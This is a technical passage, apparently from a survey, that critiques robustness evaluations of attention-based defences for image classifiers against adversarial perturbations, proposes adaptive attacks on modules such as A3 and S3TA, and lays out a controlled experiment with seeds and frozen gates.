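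CAS and CIFS are more similar to k-winners-take-all, because their channel weights jump when the internal prediction changes. But with ten classes, CAS has only ten possible sets of weights, far fewer than the possible sets of winners in a layer with rank selection. An evaluator could therefore avoid jumps within each run by attacking CAS ten times per image, each time fixing the weights to those of one class and perturbing the image so that the internal classifier predicts that class.

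Gonçalves and colleagues cite the failure of k-winners-take-all as a reason for giving A3 a smooth mask. A smooth mask avoids the jumps in k-winners-take-all, but its gradients may still not be useful to an attack. The mask can saturate, and the module can change the attack's loss without bringing the image closer to being misclassified.

### Attention and logit pairing

A defence can also appear strong because its designers never attacked it directly. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to have similar attention maps for an image and its attacked version. They did not add an attention module. The maps are computed from the activations of an ordinary ResNet, and the defence consists of two extra loss terms:

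$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\big\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\big\|_2 + \beta \sum_j \left\| \frac{Q_j(x+\delta)}{\|Q_j(x+\delta)\|_2} - \frac{Q_j(x)}{\|Q_j(x)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

The term with $\alpha$ is logit pairing, which penalises differences between the two images' class scores $z$. The term with $\beta$ compares the images' attention maps $Q_j$ at several layers $j$, after scaling each map to length 1. A spatial map shows how active each position is, but not which channels are active there. If an attack moved activity from "cat" channels to "dog" channels at the same positions, the maps could stay the same while the prediction changed.

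Goodman and colleagues tested the defence with up to 200 steps of PGD at budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. They describe these attacks as unusually strong because most budgets are much smaller. But the attacker did not know the defended network's parameters. In the "gray-box" test, where the attacker knew the architecture and the defence method, the undefended ResNet-101 scored 0% on the flower images, which suggests that the perturbations were computed on that network and transferred to the others.

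Carlini and colleagues pointed out that an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier has to give all these squares the same label, so if the classes are equally common, its robust accuracy cannot exceed chance. The table compares this limit with the gray-box results at 0.5, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | Highest possible robust accuracy | Adversarial training | Logit pairing | Attention pairing | Both pairings |
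|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 17 | 6 | 34 | 23 | 24 | 50 |
| Part of ImageNet | 4 | 25 | 76 | 54 | 76 | 82 |
| Dogs and cats | 2 | 50 | 51 | 56 | 50 | 67 |

The combined method's accuracy exceeded the limit on all three datasets, by 44 points on the flowers, so these figures cannot be robust accuracies. They show how badly the transferred attack performed. Doubling the attack budget from 0.25 to 0.5 also left accuracy unchanged on the ImageNet images and on the dogs and cats, which is another sign that the attack was weak.

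The combined method may still withstand transferred perturbations better than competing methods. However, the ImageNet test had only 200 images, so its lead of six points over adversarial training is only about one and a half standard errors. On the flower images, each pairing term alone did worse than adversarial training, and Goodman and colleagues do not explain why the combination did so much better.

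Logit pairing already had a poor record. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow introduced it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) and claimed the best accuracy to date under white-box and black-box attacks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-examined it a few months later in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which Zoran and colleagues cite for the finding that logit pairing performs poorly under stronger attacks. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. If the logit term makes gradient attacks fail, adding a term for attention maps does not fix the problem. Goodman and colleagues did not run the white-box attack that could have revealed it.

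### Adaptive tests of attention modules

The attacks on CAS and CIFS described earlier were partly adaptive, because they included the modules' internal predictions in the loss. When Yan and colleagues let the attacker vary the weight $\lambda$, CAS lost its advantage, but CIFS still had a lead at the end of training. They concluded that CAS is not guaranteed to help. Replacing the modules' choice of weights with a smooth approximation might make the attack even stronger.

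*FACM* (2022) proposes a rival defence and compares it with CAS. The rival was more robust than CAS under all the white-box and query-based attacks tested except NAttack. In the original CAS paper, NAttack lowered accuracy much less than PGD did, so it is probably a poor test of the module. No attack in the comparison appears to target CAS specifically.

Kim, Cho and colleagues tested FSR with standard attacks, which can compute gradients through its smooth mask. Gonçalves and colleagues later also tested it with AutoAttack. An attack designed for FSR could also target its auxiliary classifier, or cause the mask to label useful features as non-robust so that the module repairs them unnecessarily.

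The A3 paper contains no attack designed for the module, but some of its results indicate what such an attack should change. Gonçalves and colleagues ran the trained network with A3 reversed, so that it amplified the features instead of shrinking them. In this mode, accuracy was 47.81% under PGD-100 on the cross-entropy loss and 50.69% under the attack on the Carlini–Wagner loss. In the normal mode, it was 57.01% and 52.33%, respectively. Cross-entropy was the weaker loss only when the module shrank the features, which supports the earlier explanation that PGD is less effective because part of its optimization goes into shrinking the class scores.

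The reversed network also kept 45.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.64 points more than the plain network. Running the module in the wrong direction therefore removed less than half of the gain, further evidence that much of the benefit comes from the trained weights.

An attack on A3 should use a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, or hold the scaling factor $f_m$ constant when computing gradients. Holding part of a module constant would usually weaken an attack, but here it would stop PGD from raising the loss without changing the prediction. A simpler option is to switch A3 off, run PGD-100 on the remaining network, and transfer the perturbations to the full one. With the module off, PGD-100 left 48.87% accuracy. If A3 does little more than rescale the scores, the same perturbations should reduce the full network's accuracy to about that level, well below the 57.01% that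 direct PGD left. AutoAttack already includes losses suited to A3, so the 47.28% accuracy it left would probably fall much less under these adapted attacks.

Feature denoising and the sequential model S3TA use smooth weights, so standard attacks can differentiate through them. Zoran and colleagues tried the same series of stronger attacks on both. With 1,000 steps of PGD, increasing the number of random starts from one to 100 lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for feature denoising and about one point for S3TA. They also plotted S3TA's loss around an image and found that it was fairly smooth. These results make severe gradient masking less likely, but the attacks were all general-purpose.

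S3TA can be attacked more specifically because its controller uses the class scores from one glance to decide where to look next. An attacker could raise the loss at every glance instead of only the last, or add a loss term that draws attention away from the object. Standard PGD already drew attention away to some extent in the bloodhound example. Without a more specialised attack, the measured accuracy is a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than it could be, but this is not evidence that S3TA would fail under such an attack.

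### A test for robustness claims

A convincing test of an attention module would separate the module's effect from the effects of extra parameters, chance, weak attacks and changes in training. For SE, this requires three kinds of network and a modified version of the third.

| Version | Extra parameters | Gates at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | None |
| Matched control | Yes | The same for every image |
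| SE | Yes | Computed from each image |
| SE, frozen after training | Yes | Fixed at each channel's average gate |

The matched control feeds a constant vector into SE's two small layers instead of the channel averages. It has the same number of parameters as SE, but its gates do not depend on the image. If the control is as robust as the network with SE, image-dependent gating is not the cause of the gain. For a module with extra loss terms, such as A3, the experimenter should also train a plain network with those terms, or with the nearest equivalent that does not need the module.

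Training each of the three networks with five seeds takes 15 runs. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.21 points across seeds, as Huang and colleagues found, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.13 points, and a gain of half a point would be clear evidence of an improvement. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.76 points, as Habibi and colleagues measured, the same gain would be only about one standard deviation of the difference. The experimenter should choose the stopping point of every run on separate validation images.

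The evaluator should then run AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on all versions, with the same test images and equal numbers of steps and restarts. The adaptive attack should include perturbations transferred between the versions, since the frozen network is a close copy of the one with working gates. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. To check that the attack works, the evaluator can raise the perturbation budget to 0.5, where accuracy should fall to chance.

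Freezing the gates shows how much of the benefit depends on their response to the image. Removing SE would be a poor test, because the later layers were trained on rescaled channels. A frozen gate only multiplies a channel by a constant, which the experimenter could build into the weights of the preceding convolution. If the frozen network keeps its advantage over the plain one, the benefit comes from weights that an ordinary network could also have. If it loses the advantage but classifies unperturbed images as well as before, the benefit came from the gates' response to the image. If its accuracy on unperturbed images also falls, the result is ambiguous, and the experimenter would have to retrain the network briefly with the gates still frozen before attacking it again.
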